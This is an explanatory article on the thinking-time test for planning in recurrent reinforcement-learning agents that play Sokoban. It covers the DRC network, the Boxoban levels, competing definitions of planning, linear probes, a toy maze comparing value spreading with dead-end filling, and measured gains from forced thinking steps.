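# Extra Thinking Time as a Test of Whether an Agent Plans When It Acts

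## The thinking-time test and the agents it was built for

In the thinking-time test, an experimenter takes a program already trained to play a puzzle game well and makes it wait at the start of each puzzle while its network keeps computing, then lets it play. Some programs solve more puzzles after the wait. Researchers have offered this gain as evidence that the programs plan, meaning they work out where their moves would lead before making them.

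In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment and learns from numerical rewards. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a probability for each available action. Its model is whatever part of it predicts how the environment will change if it takes a given action. A chess program's model is the rules of chess, which its programmers wrote in, while other agents learn their models. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict a game's next picture and reward from the current picture and a proposed action, and they fed those predictions to the policy.

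Model-free training adjusts a policy from reward alone, with no separate model built in. Nothing stops a network trained this way from developing some internal machinery that does a model's job, and the dispute is over whether certain networks have done so. Decision-time planning means choosing the next action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions at the moment of choice. (Some agents consult a model only during training, to improve the policy in advance; the literature calls this background planning, and the thinking-time test is not about it.)

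### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

The agents play Sokoban, a puzzle on a grid of walls and floor. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is on the far side. The player cannot pull boxes. A level is complete when every box is on a target square. The agents' version has four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 board whose outer ring is wall, leaving an 8 × 8 area for play.

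The game is hard because the player can't pull boxes. A box in a corner can never leave it, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a straight outer wall can slide along the wall but never away from it, so if that wall has no free target, the level is lost, though the game continues. The order in which boxes are placed also matters, since a box on the nearest target may block the only route for another box. Weber and colleagues chose the game because mistakes are often irreversible and a human player has to think ahead.

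Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all such problems. His result concerns boards of any size, but ordinary search can solve ten-by-ten levels. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) used A\*, a standard search algorithm, to find optimal solutions in a few seconds to 15 minutes per level on one processor. Researchers can therefore compare an agent's solution with an optimal one, which is rare in work on neural networks.

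The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses a little on every step, and the size of this penalty differs between experiments. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which reports the DeepMind experiment that later ones build on, sets it at 0.01. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, who rebuilt the experiment at the research organisation FAR AI, set it at 0.1. The best agents of Weber and colleagues took about 50 steps per level. Over 50 steps, the DeepMind penalty takes 0.5 off a possible 14 and the FAR AI penalty takes 5, so the FAR AI agent loses much more by delaying, which will matter when agents start to delay of their own accord.

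The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by program and released. It has three grades:

- **Unfiltered:** 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels, straight from the generator.
- **Medium:** 450,000 training levels and 50,000 held back for testing. To make them, the team trained a small network and wiped its memory before every move. It solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated fresh levels and kept those that it failed in ten attempts.
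- **Hard:** 3,332 levels. The team trained a larger network on a mixture of the easier grades until it solved about 85%, and took levels from a separate medium set that it, too, failed ten times.

"Medium" and "hard" therefore describe difficulty for this family of networks, not for people or search programs. The medium levels are ones that a network failed to solve when it could not carry any computation over from one move to the next, so a benefit from carried-over computation is probably easier to find on them. Most researchers run the test on these levels, partly because a good agent solves about 99% of unfiltered levels and has almost no room to improve there.

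### The DRC network

The test only makes sense for an agent with a memory. A recurrent network has one: it keeps a hidden state, a block of numbers that it updates at every step and carries forward to the next. A common recurrent design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), holds a cell state *c* and an output *h*, and updates them like this:

c_new = F ⊙ c_old + G ⊙ u

h_new = O ⊙ tanh(c_new)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and *u* is the proposed new content, which the network computes from its input and its previous output. F, G and O are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old content to keep, how much new content to write, and how much of the result to pass on.

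A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state is arranged as a two-dimensional grid. In the Sokoban agents, each square of the board has 32 numbers in each layer's cell state and another 32 in the output. The network computes the gates and new content for each square from that square and its eight neighbours, using 3 × 3 grids of weights called kernels. The same kernels apply to every square, so what the network learns about pushing a box in one part of the board carries over to the rest.

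Guez and colleagues stacked several of these layers and ran the stack more than once per move. They called the result a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC(D,N), where D is the number of layers and N is the number of ticks. A tick is one pass of the network over its hidden state. If s_{t−1} is the state left over from the previous move and i_t is the current observation after some initial processing, then the new state is

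s_t = f(f(… f(s_{t−1}, i_t) …, i_t), i_t), with f applied N times.

Here f is one tick, a pass through all D layers. Each layer receives the observation, its own previous state and the output of the layer below, except that the bottom layer receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. The D layers have separate weights, but every tick reuses the same ones, so the network updates its state N times with the same computation. After the last tick, a small ordinary network takes the top layer's output and the observation and produces the action probabilities and an estimate of future reward, which is used in training. The state s_t then carries over to the next move.

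A 3 × 3 kernel moves information one square per layer. Most of the research concerns DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs them for three ticks per move. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) count this as nine layers of sequential computation. At one square per layer, information can travel about nine squares per move, which is enough to cross the board in a straight line but not to follow a long route that winds around walls.

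The network has one shortcut for moving information across the board, which Guez and colleagues call pool-and-inject. At each tick, the network takes the average and maximum of each of its 32 channels over the whole board, mixes these values, and gives every square a copy of the result at the next tick. The shortcut can signal to every square almost at once that something is present on the board, but not where it is. When the team removed the shortcut, the agent learned more slowly at first but ended up performing just as well.

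Nothing in this design is specific to planning. It has no component that simulates a push and no tree of possible futures. Guez and colleagues kept it general on purpose and trained it model-free, on reward alone. Three versions of DRC(3,3) recur in the literature, the third from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and they are not quite the same agent:

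| DRC(3,3) agent | What the network receives | Cost per step | Training | Unfiltered test levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues | 80 × 80 colour image | 0.01 | 1 billion steps | 99% |
| Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | 10 × 10 colour image, one pixel per square | 0.1 | 2 billion steps | 99.3% |
| Bush and colleagues | 8 × 8 grid of symbols | 0.01 | 250 million steps | 97.3% |

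These are small networks by current standards. The FAR AI one has 1.29 million weights.

### Running the test

The experimenter starts from a finished agent and changes none of its weights. For each level the procedure goes as follows.

1. Show the network the opening position and let it run its usual N ticks.
2. Throw away the action that it produces, so that the board stays as it was.
3. Keep the updated hidden state, show the same position again, and repeat until the network has done this n times.
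4. Let the agent play normally from there.

Each of the n repetitions is a thinking step. For DRC(3,3), five thinking steps add 15 ticks, or 45 layers of computation, before the first move. The experimenter tests the agent on the same set of levels with several values of n, including zero. The thinking-time gain is the success rate with n thinking steps minus the success rate with none. The first position fully shows a Sokoban level, so repeating it adds no information, and any change in the agent's play comes from the extra processing of its hidden state.

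Guez and colleagues replaced the agent's chosen action with "do nothing" for up to ten steps, and tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' agent had no such action, so they repeatedly fed in the first observation and advanced the hidden state for up to 16 steps, on 50,000 medium levels. Bush and colleagues tested up to five steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels. The first two groups' largest gains on medium levels were just under five percentage points.

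The test does not work on an agent without memory between moves. Guez and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a deep network that processes each observation from scratch, and it plays Sokoban well. Repeating a position does not change its output. A zero gain would therefore not show whether the ResNet plans, since any planning it does has to happen in a single pass through its layers.

### Three definitions of planning, and a distinction

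What the gain could show depends on how planning is defined, and the researchers involved disagree about that. The traditional definition in reinforcement learning, for which Guez and colleagues cite the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, is based on mechanism. An agent plans when it deliberates explicitly with a model, typically by running the model forward to see which future situations its actions would produce. DeepMind's MuZero clearly meets this definition because it learns a model of its game and runs a tree search over the model's predictions before each move. A DRC agent does not, because nobody gave it an explicit model or a search procedure.

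Guez and colleagues were not satisfied with that. They imagined a deep network trained on examples from a genuine planner until it reproduced the planner's behaviour almost perfectly, and asked whether a definition of planning should exclude it because of what goes on inside. They preferred to set the mechanism aside and take what they called a behaviourist approach, which treats planning as a property of how the agent interacts with its environment. On their account, an agent that plans should show three properties.

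An agent that plans should generalise easily to new situations. Sokoban has far too many positions to store an answer for each, but a planner can work out answers as it needs them. DRC(3,3), trained only on levels with four boxes, lost 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven, while the smaller DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%.

An agent that plans should need little training data, since learning a game's rules presumably takes less experience than learning to judge every position. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a gap of 6.5% between its success rates on training levels and new levels, compared with 33.5% for DRC(1,1).

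The agent should also make good use of additional thinking time, which is what the test measures. Of the three properties, only this one directly concerns what the agent does when it chooses a move. Generalisation and data efficiency result from training, and the agent could have both because it learned good reflexes. The thinking-time test keeps the training fixed and varies only the computation before the move. Whether the test is enough to justify the word "planning" is contested.

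Bush and colleagues thought that behaviour could settle only part of the question, since some other mechanism might produce planning-like behaviour in the same environments. Their own definition concerns what happens inside the agent. A plan is a sequence of potential future actions, and an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. It can make those predictions by any method. They point out that this is close to how neuroscientists and the older tradition of symbolic AI understand planning, and that it differs from the reinforcement-learning definition only in not requiring an explicit model.

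The three definitions lead to different conclusions about whether the imitation network plans. It does not plan under the traditional definition, but it does under the behavioural one if it generalises, learns efficiently and benefits from extra time. Under Bush and colleagues' definition, nobody can tell without examining what the network computes, because it might have learned to predict consequences, as its teacher did, or it might have learned a very large number of good reflexes.

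Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also distinguish having a plan from searching. A plan is a sequence of future actions represented somewhere in the network's activations. A search generates several candidate plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. An agent that recognises a familiar layout and recalls the one route that usually works has a plan but has not searched. Comparing outcomes requires predicting them, so evidence of search is also evidence of a model, in the loose sense of something that predicts the effects of actions. Evidence of a plan alone is weaker, because it shows that the network has settled on future moves but not how it arrived at them.

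### Probes and F1 scores

Both of these groups had to find out what a network's activations represent, and their main tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one specified piece of information from the activations. Bush and colleagues, for instance, trained probes to predict, for each square on the board, whether the agent would next push a box off it up, down, left or right, or would never push one off it. Their smallest probe takes the 32 cell-state numbers that one layer holds for a square, computes a weighted sum for each of the five answers, and picks the answer with the highest sum. It has only 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. As a check, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board, and it did far worse. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To test whether the agent uses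 it, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the moves change as predicted, which is called an intervention.

Accuracy is a poor way to grade such a probe, because on most squares the right answer is "never". If boxes will leave 6 of the 64 squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is right on 58 of them, or 91%, without detecting any of the moves. The F1 score avoids this problem. For a given answer, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct, and recall R is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 is high only when both are high. Bush and colleagues report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for all five answers. If all four directions occur among the six squares that boxes leave, the probe that always predicts "never" scores about 0.95 on "never" and zero on every direction, which gives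 a macro F1 of 0.19.

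## What a gain from extra time does and does not imply

Anyone who concludes from a thinking-time gain that an agent plans at decision time is making two claims, and planning requires both to be true. The computation claim is that the network does useful sequential computation when the agent chooses an action, with each pass improving the result of the previous one. The prediction claim is that this computation predicts the consequences of the agent's possible actions.

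A gain from extra time is direct evidence for the computation claim. The two conditions of the test differ mainly in the number of passes, so if the agent solves more levels after the wait, and the experimenter has ruled out a few artefacts, the extra passes did something useful. The prediction claim needs a further argument, because many procedures improve with repetition without predicting anything about actions. Long division, for example, produces another correct digit in each round.

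Guez and colleagues reasoned that an agent that plans should gain from extra thinking time. Using a gain as evidence of planning reverses this inference, and the reversed inference is reasonable only if little besides planning produces a gain.

### What the researchers conclude

Guez and colleagues wrote that their networks had learned a scalable strategy, refined through a series of identical steps, and so exhibited "one of the essential properties of a planning algorithm". The part about identical steps matches the computation claim almost word for word. In their discussion, they also argued that the gain from extra time and the generalisation results suggest that the networks learn an algorithm for approximate planning. That inference is reasonable under their behavioural definition of planning, which doesn't require a model, but it goes beyond the evidence if "planning" has its traditional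 meaning.

The FAR AI group called the gain highly suggestive of planning when it announced its replication in 2024. The revised version of its paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), is more guarded. It criticizes Guez and colleagues for claiming internal planning without defining it precisely. The 2024 paper distinguishes having a plan from searching, and reports strong evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it. It also concludes, with low confidence, that the network does not search among alternative plans, even though it gains from extra time, because the group could not find a representation of how good each candidate plan was.

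Bush and colleagues were the most cautious about inferring planning from behaviour alone, since the agent might merely have learned complex heuristics. They saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and measured how many extra medium levels each copy solved with five thinking steps and how well a probe could read its plans. The two measurements correlated strongly. But the agent was also getting better at Sokoban in general during this period, which could have raised both, so the correlation is weaker evidence for the prediction claim than their interventions on the network.

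### One maze, two rules

A maze small enough to solve by hand shows why the prediction claim needs separate evidence. In the drawing, # is a wall, letters are open cells, and G is the goal. The player moves one cell at a time.

```
#########
#abcdefG#
###h#i###
###j#####
###k#####
#########
```

The player may start in any of the ten cells other than G, which gives ten instances of the problem. Solving an instance means identifying the whole route from the start to G.

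Value spreading works outwards from the goal. G holds the number 0 and every other cell is blank. At each iteration, every cell receives the value

v(s) = max over moves a of [ v(s′) − 1 ],

where s′ is the cell in which move a lands, and blank cells do not count. After one iteration f holds −1. After two, e holds −2, and after three, d and i both hold −3. Once a start cell has a number, the player can walk to G by always stepping to the neighbouring cell with the highest number, so that instance is solved. This is a simple case of value iteration, a textbook planning method.

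Dead-end filling does not use distance. At each iteration, every open cell with exactly one open neighbour becomes wall, unless it is the start or the goal. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a paper on neural networks that fill in masked symbols, explains why this is safe: a path that entered such a cell would have to turn back. Filling the cell can turn its neighbour into a new dead end, and in a maze without loops the process stops when only the route is left. For a player starting at a, the first iteration fills k and i, the second fills j, and the third fills h, leaving the top corridor.

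Running both rules from all ten starts gives these totals:

| Iterations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances solved by value spreading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Instances solved by dead-end filling | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose each rule is an agent that normally gets two iterations, and we give it three thinking steps of one iteration each. Value spreading goes from two instances to seven, a gain of 50 percentage points, and dead-end filling goes from three to nine, a gain of 60. Both rules pass the thinking-time test, but dead-end filling gains more even though it doesn't use the effects of moves.

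The rules solve different instances at different times, which the totals don't show. For a player at k, the cell farthest from the goal, value spreading needs seven iterations and dead-end filling needs two. For a player at f, beside the goal, value spreading needs one iteration and dead-end filling needs six, because it has to erase nearly the whole maze first. An experimenter who recorded which instances were solved, and not just the success rate, could tell the rules apart.

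Trained networks can learn something like the filling rule. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) describes a network whose output agreed with dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes.

Dead-end filling only requires counting openings, without assigning an outcome to any move or comparing moves with each other. One could object that it still depends on the effects of moves, since an "open neighbour" is just a cell that a move can reach. The justification for the rule does depend on them, because it involves paths and turning back. But somebody could use a model of the maze to work out that the rule is sound, and then apply the rule without the model.

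### Does value spreading contain a model?

The term s′ in the formula predicts where a move will take the player, so it is a tiny model. It amounts to the rule that moving right puts the player one cell to the right unless there is a wall.

A sceptic can reply that the same numbers appear without any mention of actions. Programs that lay out wires on a chip number the cells of a grid in waves, marking every unnumbered neighbour of a cell marked i with i + 1, although a wire takes no actions. If a network does this to the picture of a maze, its arithmetic is the same as value spreading, and whether to call it prediction seems a matter of taste.

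The difference shows if the passage between c and d becomes one-way, so that the player can step left from d to c but not right from c to d. Six of the ten starts (a, b, c, h, j and k) then have no route to the goal. Value spreading that takes s′ from the actual moves never fills in those six cells. The wave method still numbers all ten, and dead-end filling still gives a route from a to G that goes the wrong way through the passage. An experimenter could try this on a trained agent, provided that the agent had met one-way passages during training and could see them in the picture. Extra iterations correct neither the wave method nor dead-end filling, so more thinking time would not help an agent that used either one.

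Sokoban has this asymmetry because the player can push boxes but not pull them. Following numbers that spread from a target through every open square would lead the player to attempt impossible pushes. That is a reason to expect a fuller model in a network that plays Sokoban well than in one that solves mazes, but the reason comes from the game's rules, and the gain from extra thinking time doesn't strengthen it. Direct evidence had to come from the network's weights. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues studied path channels, the parts of the network's state that hold its intended routes. They found that the kernels extending a route encode the change of position that each move produces, and that negative values stop routes from running into walls. They call this part of a learned transition model, and it is only a part, since a kernel that shifts a route by one square covers only some of the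 rules about boxes.

### Other routes to a gain

Dead-end filling is a case of iterative refinement, which means repeatedly applying one update rule to improve an answer step by step, whether or not the rule predicts the effects of actions. Iterative refinement is the most serious rival to planning as an explanation of the gain, but there are others, and experimenters can test the predictions of each.

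| Explanation | What the extra time does | What an experimenter should see |
|---|---|---|
| Local iterative refinement | Repeats an update that improves the answer without predicting what actions do | The gain builds over many steps; the instances solved last are those that are hard for the update rule, and where the rule breaks down no amount of time helps |
| A hidden state that starts empty | Brings the network's memory to the condition it normally has in mid-game | The gain is complete after a step or two and is similar on easy and hard levels; a pause in mid-level brings nothing |
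| Averaging of noise | Combines several noisy readings of one position | The error falls roughly as 1/√n over n readings, and the gain vanishes when nothing is noisy |
| Extra samples | Allows several attempts, one of which may succeed | With k independent attempts, success follows 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate of one attempt |
| Changed time limits | Leaves the agent more moves before the episode ends | Even agents without memory gain, and the newly solved levels are ones where they used to run out of time |

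Some of these have little purchase on the Sokoban experiments. The picture of the board is exact and the network's passes are deterministic, so there is no noise in the input to average away. The agent also gets one attempt per level. Extra samples matter much more for systems that can try again: five independent attempts turn a success rate of 20% into 67%, with no improvement in any single attempt. (If a system makes several attempts internally and uses predicted outcomes to choose among them, that is search. If the real environment reveals which attempt worked, it is retrying.)

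Extra thinking steps do not give the agent additional moves under the time limit. Guez and colleagues cap an episode at 120 frames. If ten thinking steps count towards the cap, the agent has 110 frames left to play in, and losing frames can only hurt it. If the experimenter adds the steps on top, the agent has its usual 120. Guez and colleagues also ran the test on an ordinary LSTM without the grid structure. It did not improve, which is evidence against any explanation under which every agent with a memory would gain. The comparison is imperfect because such networks play much worse. A larger one, with three layers and three ticks, solved 74% of unfiltered levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 99%. A network that has learned very little may have nothing for extra time to improve.

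The empty hidden state is a harder explanation to rule out. A DRC agent starts each level with nothing in memory and makes its first move before the network has related distant boxes to distant targets. Extra steps fill that memory, which could help even without planning. But a planner would also use those steps to fill its memory with a plan. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to look at how many steps the gain takes to build up, on which levels it appears, and what happens when the pause comes later in the level.

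None of these checks rules out iterative refinement, because it fully satisfies the computation claim. The refinement need not be a recognisable algorithm. The extra passes make the network effectively deeper, and a deeper network may just extract better features from the picture, as a deeper image classifier does.

A gain from extra time can arise from an even simpler process. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) gives a theoretical treatment of an agent that can take "thought actions", which change its internal state but not the world. In the paper's example, the agent stands in a corridor of ten cells with a reward at the right-hand end. It always walks left in one internal state and always walks right in the other, and a single thought switches between them. Each step, whether thought or movement, discounts the eventual reward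 by a factor of 0.9, so a thought reduces the reward's value. But walking left yields no reward, and after one round of training the agent learns to think first and then walk right.

The thought helps because it gives the agent access to a better habit that it already had. Hanna and Corrado describe this as thinking "without any notion of forward prediction and search". They prove that training will replace an immediate action with a thought only if the agent's expected reward is higher in the new internal state than in the old one, and the proof places no condition on how the new state comes to be better. Their agent chooses to think, whereas the Sokoban experimenter forces the agent to wait. But a forced wait that happened to put the agent in a better internal state would also produce a gain from extra time.

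### Planners that show no gain

Errors in the other direction are possible too, and a planner can fail the test in at least four ways.

An agent may gain nothing from extra time because its computation has already converged. In the maze, value spreading solves everything after seven iterations, and the eighth changes nothing. One of the maze networks that Knutson and colleagues tested had the same accuracy after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations at every maze size, including sizes at which it still made mistakes. Extra time also has less to add as an agent's habits improve. Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy for their thinking agents never takes a thought action, because a thought only delays the reward. After ten rounds of training, their corridor agent walks right without taking any thought actions.

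An agent that plans may gain nothing from extra time because its search depth is fixed. A chess program that looks exactly three moves ahead gives the same answer after a second or an hour. Networks without recurrence also have a fixed depth, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in one of them, a ResNet that plays Sokoban. Recurrent networks can run into a softer limit. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted DRC(3,3) to larger boards and tested it on long zig-zag corridors that need no clever moves. It solved them up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 upwards, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

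An agent may gain little from extra time because it already pauses when a level is difficult, so a forced wait replaces time it would have taken anyway. In the same FAR AI paper, most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The gain later plateaued on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones, and the researchers speculated that the shrinkage came from the network getting better at judging when to think. If they are right, a falling gain can accompany an improvement in how the agent uses its time.

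An agent that plans when it acts may also do worse with extra time because its model is poor. Hanna and Corrado note that decision-time planning helps most when the agent's policy is flawed and its model is accurate. With an inaccurate model, errors accumulate as the agent looks further ahead. For example, a model that predicts each move correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets an entire 5-move sequence right 77% of the time and a 20-move sequence only 36% of the time.

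Extra steps can also put a network in conditions that did not occur in its training, such as receiving the same position twenty times in a row. In the FAR AI experiments, success fell slightly when the network took more than 16 thinking steps.

### How much a gain should change one's mind

Since the gain turns up without planning and planning without the gain, the test can only shift probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

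odds after = odds before × P(gain | planner) / P(gain | non-planner)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A "planner" here is an agent for which both the computation claim and the prediction claim are true. The figures below are invented for illustration, because estimating the real ones would require many agents whose workings researchers already understood.

Suppose that, before the test, a reader gives a 30% chance that a certain recurrent agent plans. Suppose also that 80% of planners show a gain, with the others missing it for reasons like those above, and that 50% of non-planners show one. The odds that the agent plans are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 before the test. If the agent shows a gain, the odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6, which gives 0.69, or a probability of about 41%. The reader should then be somewhat more confident that the agent plans, but should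 still think it more likely that it doesn't.

On the same figures, a failure to gain has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, which lowers the reader's probability that the agent plans from 30% to about 15%. This shifts the odds more than a gain does, but the size of the shift depends heavily on planners rarely failing to gain. If only 60% of planners gained, a failure to gain would leave the probability at 26%.

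The reader's 41% depends mostly on the 50% rate for non-planners, which averages over different kinds of agent. Suppose half of the non-planners are refiners, like dead-end filling, of which 90% gain, and the other half are reflex players, of which 10% gain through some artefact. If careful controls brought the reflex players' rate down to zero, the rate for non-planners as a whole would fall only from 50% to 45%, and the reader's 41% would rise to 43%. Such controls can make the computation claim nearly certain while barely changing the probability of the prediction claim.

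A test on which refiners and planners behave differently is much stronger evidence than a gain from extra time. Suppose 80% of planners and 10% of non-planners correctly handle a change in what moves do, such as the one-way door, and that this result is independent of the gain given whether the agent plans. Passing the test then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises a reader's probability that the agent plans from 41% to about 85%.

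Repeating the thinking-time test on more copies of the same design adds much less evidence than it seems to. Guez and colleagues' five networks share an architecture, a game and a training method. If that combination tends to produce refiners, all five will probably be refiners and all five will gain from extra time. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 five times, as if the gains were independent, would give 82% and overstate the evidence.

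## Forced thinking steps in Sokoban

### Three measurements of the gain

Guez and colleagues were the first to find this gain. Their five DRC networks, trained only on unfiltered levels, solved about five percentage points more of the same 5,000 medium levels when given up to ten thinking steps.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues released the first version of their replication in July 2024. Their DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of 50,000 medium levels with no thinking steps and 81.3% with six, the best result. It did slightly worse with more steps, up to 16. The 4.7-point gain is close to the 4.5 points they attribute to the DeepMind experiment.

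They also compared each level's outcome with six thinking steps and with none, which shows how much movement the net figure hides:

| Outcome with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| Newly failed | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher total reward | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower reward | 5.26% |
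| Failed both times | 16.50% |

With the wait, the network solved about 29% of the levels it had failed (3,435 levels) and failed about 3% of those it had solved (1,115 levels). Any disturbance of the hidden state would probably flip some levels in both directions, since a slightly different first move can lead to a very different game. But a disturbance that did nothing useful should flip about as many levels each way, and here the gains outnumber the losses by about three to one. Chance variation between levels is far too small to explain that difference, as the standard error of the net gain is about 0.13 percentage points. These results come from a single network, so the DeepMind result with five networks is better evidence of whether other copies would also gain.

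In the third measurement, by Bush and colleagues, a DRC(3,3) solved more medium and more hard levels when it waited up to five steps. Their samples are much smaller, with 1,000 levels of each difficulty. If outcomes changed as often as they did for the FAR AI network, a gain measured on 1,000 levels would have a standard error of almost one point. To compare training checkpoints, they also describe counting the levels that the agent fails by default but solves with five thinking steps. This count leaves out the levels that the agent solves by default but fails after waiting. For the FAR AI network, it would give a gain of 6.9 points, compared with a net gain of 4.6.

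The gain is modest compared with the gain from training on medium levels. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) directly on medium levels, and it solved 91.5% of them. Six thinking steps seem to close roughly a third of the gap between a network trained on easier levels and that network, though the two come from different laboratories and are not strictly comparable.

### What the agent does differently

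Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspected that, without thinking steps, the network sometimes acts at once on a greedy solution for some of the boxes and puts a box where it makes the rest of the level impossible. They measured the average time at which the first, second, third and fourth box reached a target. Across all levels, every box arrived earlier after thinking. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without any, the first three boxes arrived later and the fourth arrived earlier. The later arrival of the first three fits the suspicion, because the network no longer places the easy boxes first.

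The time for the fourth box is harder to interpret. The averages leave out any box that never reaches a target, and without thinking steps the network failed every level in this group. The no-thinking average for the fourth box can therefore only come from levels where every box reached a target at some point but all four were never on targets at once, which is an odd set of levels to average over.

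Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also describe three individual levels, each chosen from the first ten of its kind:

- In a level that thinking rescued, the network without extra time first pushes one box a single square to the right. It then goes back to put a second box on its target, but by now a third box can no longer reach its own. The network places the boxes that it still can and then mostly stands still. After six thinking steps, it puts the second box home first and solves the level.
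- In a level that thinking sped up, the network without extra time walks back and forth across the board before it touches a box, and then solves the level correctly. After thinking, it walks straight to the first box and plays the same solution.
- In a level that thinking slowed down, the network starts with a different box after the wait, then has to walk back for the one it skipped. The rest of the solution is the same, and the detour costs it reward.

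Only the first of these involves better judgement about boxes. In the second, the forced wait replaces wandering, and the evidence for that habit has its own section. So on the 19% of levels with a higher reward, the agent probably found a better solution in some cases and started the same solution sooner in others.

The network's tendency to act quickly may even make sense given its training. The test adds thinking time without penalty, but in the FAR AI training every step carried a penalty of 0.1, and the algorithm discounted future reward by 3% per step. Waiting six steps would have added 0.6 in penalties and reduced all later reward by about 17%. The network already solved 99.3% of the kind of level it trained on, so waiting on every level could have helped it solve at most seven more in a thousand. The DeepMind networks had a per-step penalty ten times smaller and still gained about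 as much from the test, so the penalty is probably not the main reason. The rarity of failures during training seems a more likely one.

### Harder levels and longer waits

If the extra steps perform computation needed to solve a level, harder levels should require more steps. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues grouped the 50,000 medium levels by the fewest thinking steps with which the network solved each one, then compared the groups on two measures of difficulty from their A\* solver.

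Levels that the network needed more thinking steps to solve tended to have longer optimal solutions. The number of thinking steps was only weakly related to the number of nodes that A\* expanded, meaning the board positions it examined before it found the solution, and this relationship was noisy for small numbers of steps.

The group suggests that the node count is a poor measure because it depends on the rule A\* uses to choose which positions to examine first. Their solver's rule adds up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls, and the network may use quite different heuristics. Another possible explanation is that solution length reflects how far a plan has to extend, while the node count is closer to the number of alternatives a searcher has to discard. A network that used its extra time to extend routes would need more time for long solutions but not much more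 for levels with many tempting wrong turns. The pattern is therefore slight evidence against a tree search like A\*, though a learned searcher with a better sense of where to look would also make A\*'s node count irrelevant.

Part of the link with solution length comes from how the group sorted the levels. Each number of thinking steps is in effect a new attempt, so a level first solved at eight steps has already gone unsolved at zero, one, two, four and six. Harder levels would take more attempts on average even if the extra steps only changed outcomes at random. The extra steps turn three failures into successes for every success they turn into a failure, which shows that their effect is not purely random, but the slope of the relationship may still overstate how closely thinking time tracks difficulty.

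DRC(1,1), the smallest network in the family, has one layer and one tick per move. Like the larger networks, it solves more medium levels when it waits, and it places its first three boxes later on the levels it solves only by waiting. Unlike with the larger networks, though, the FAR AI researchers found that the levels it needed many thinking steps to solve did not have longer solutions than those that needed few. They take this as a sign that its capacity for planning is limited.

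### The gain over training

The FAR AI network's gain, measured here as its success rate with eight thinking steps minus its rate with none, had appeared by step 70 million of two billion in training. The gain then slowly shrank on medium levels. On hard levels, the gain kept growing according to the first version of the paper but plateaued according to the revised version.

The early start matters because it shows that a network can benefit from extra thinking time while it is still a mediocre player. At 100 million steps, the network solved only 47.9% of medium levels with no extra time, but it already did better when given more.

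The group guesses that the gain from forced thinking steps shrank on medium levels because the network got better at judging when to think. A simpler possible cause is that the network had fewer failures left to fix. Its failure rate on medium levels fell from 52.1% at 100 million steps to 23.4% at the end, so the gain in percentage points would have shrunk even if the thinking steps had fixed a constant share of failures. On hard levels, the network still failed 57.2% of the time at the end, which left plenty of room for gains. Separating the two causes would require knowing the share of failures that the thinking steps fixed at each stage of training, not just the difference in success rates.

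### Networks that gain little or nothing

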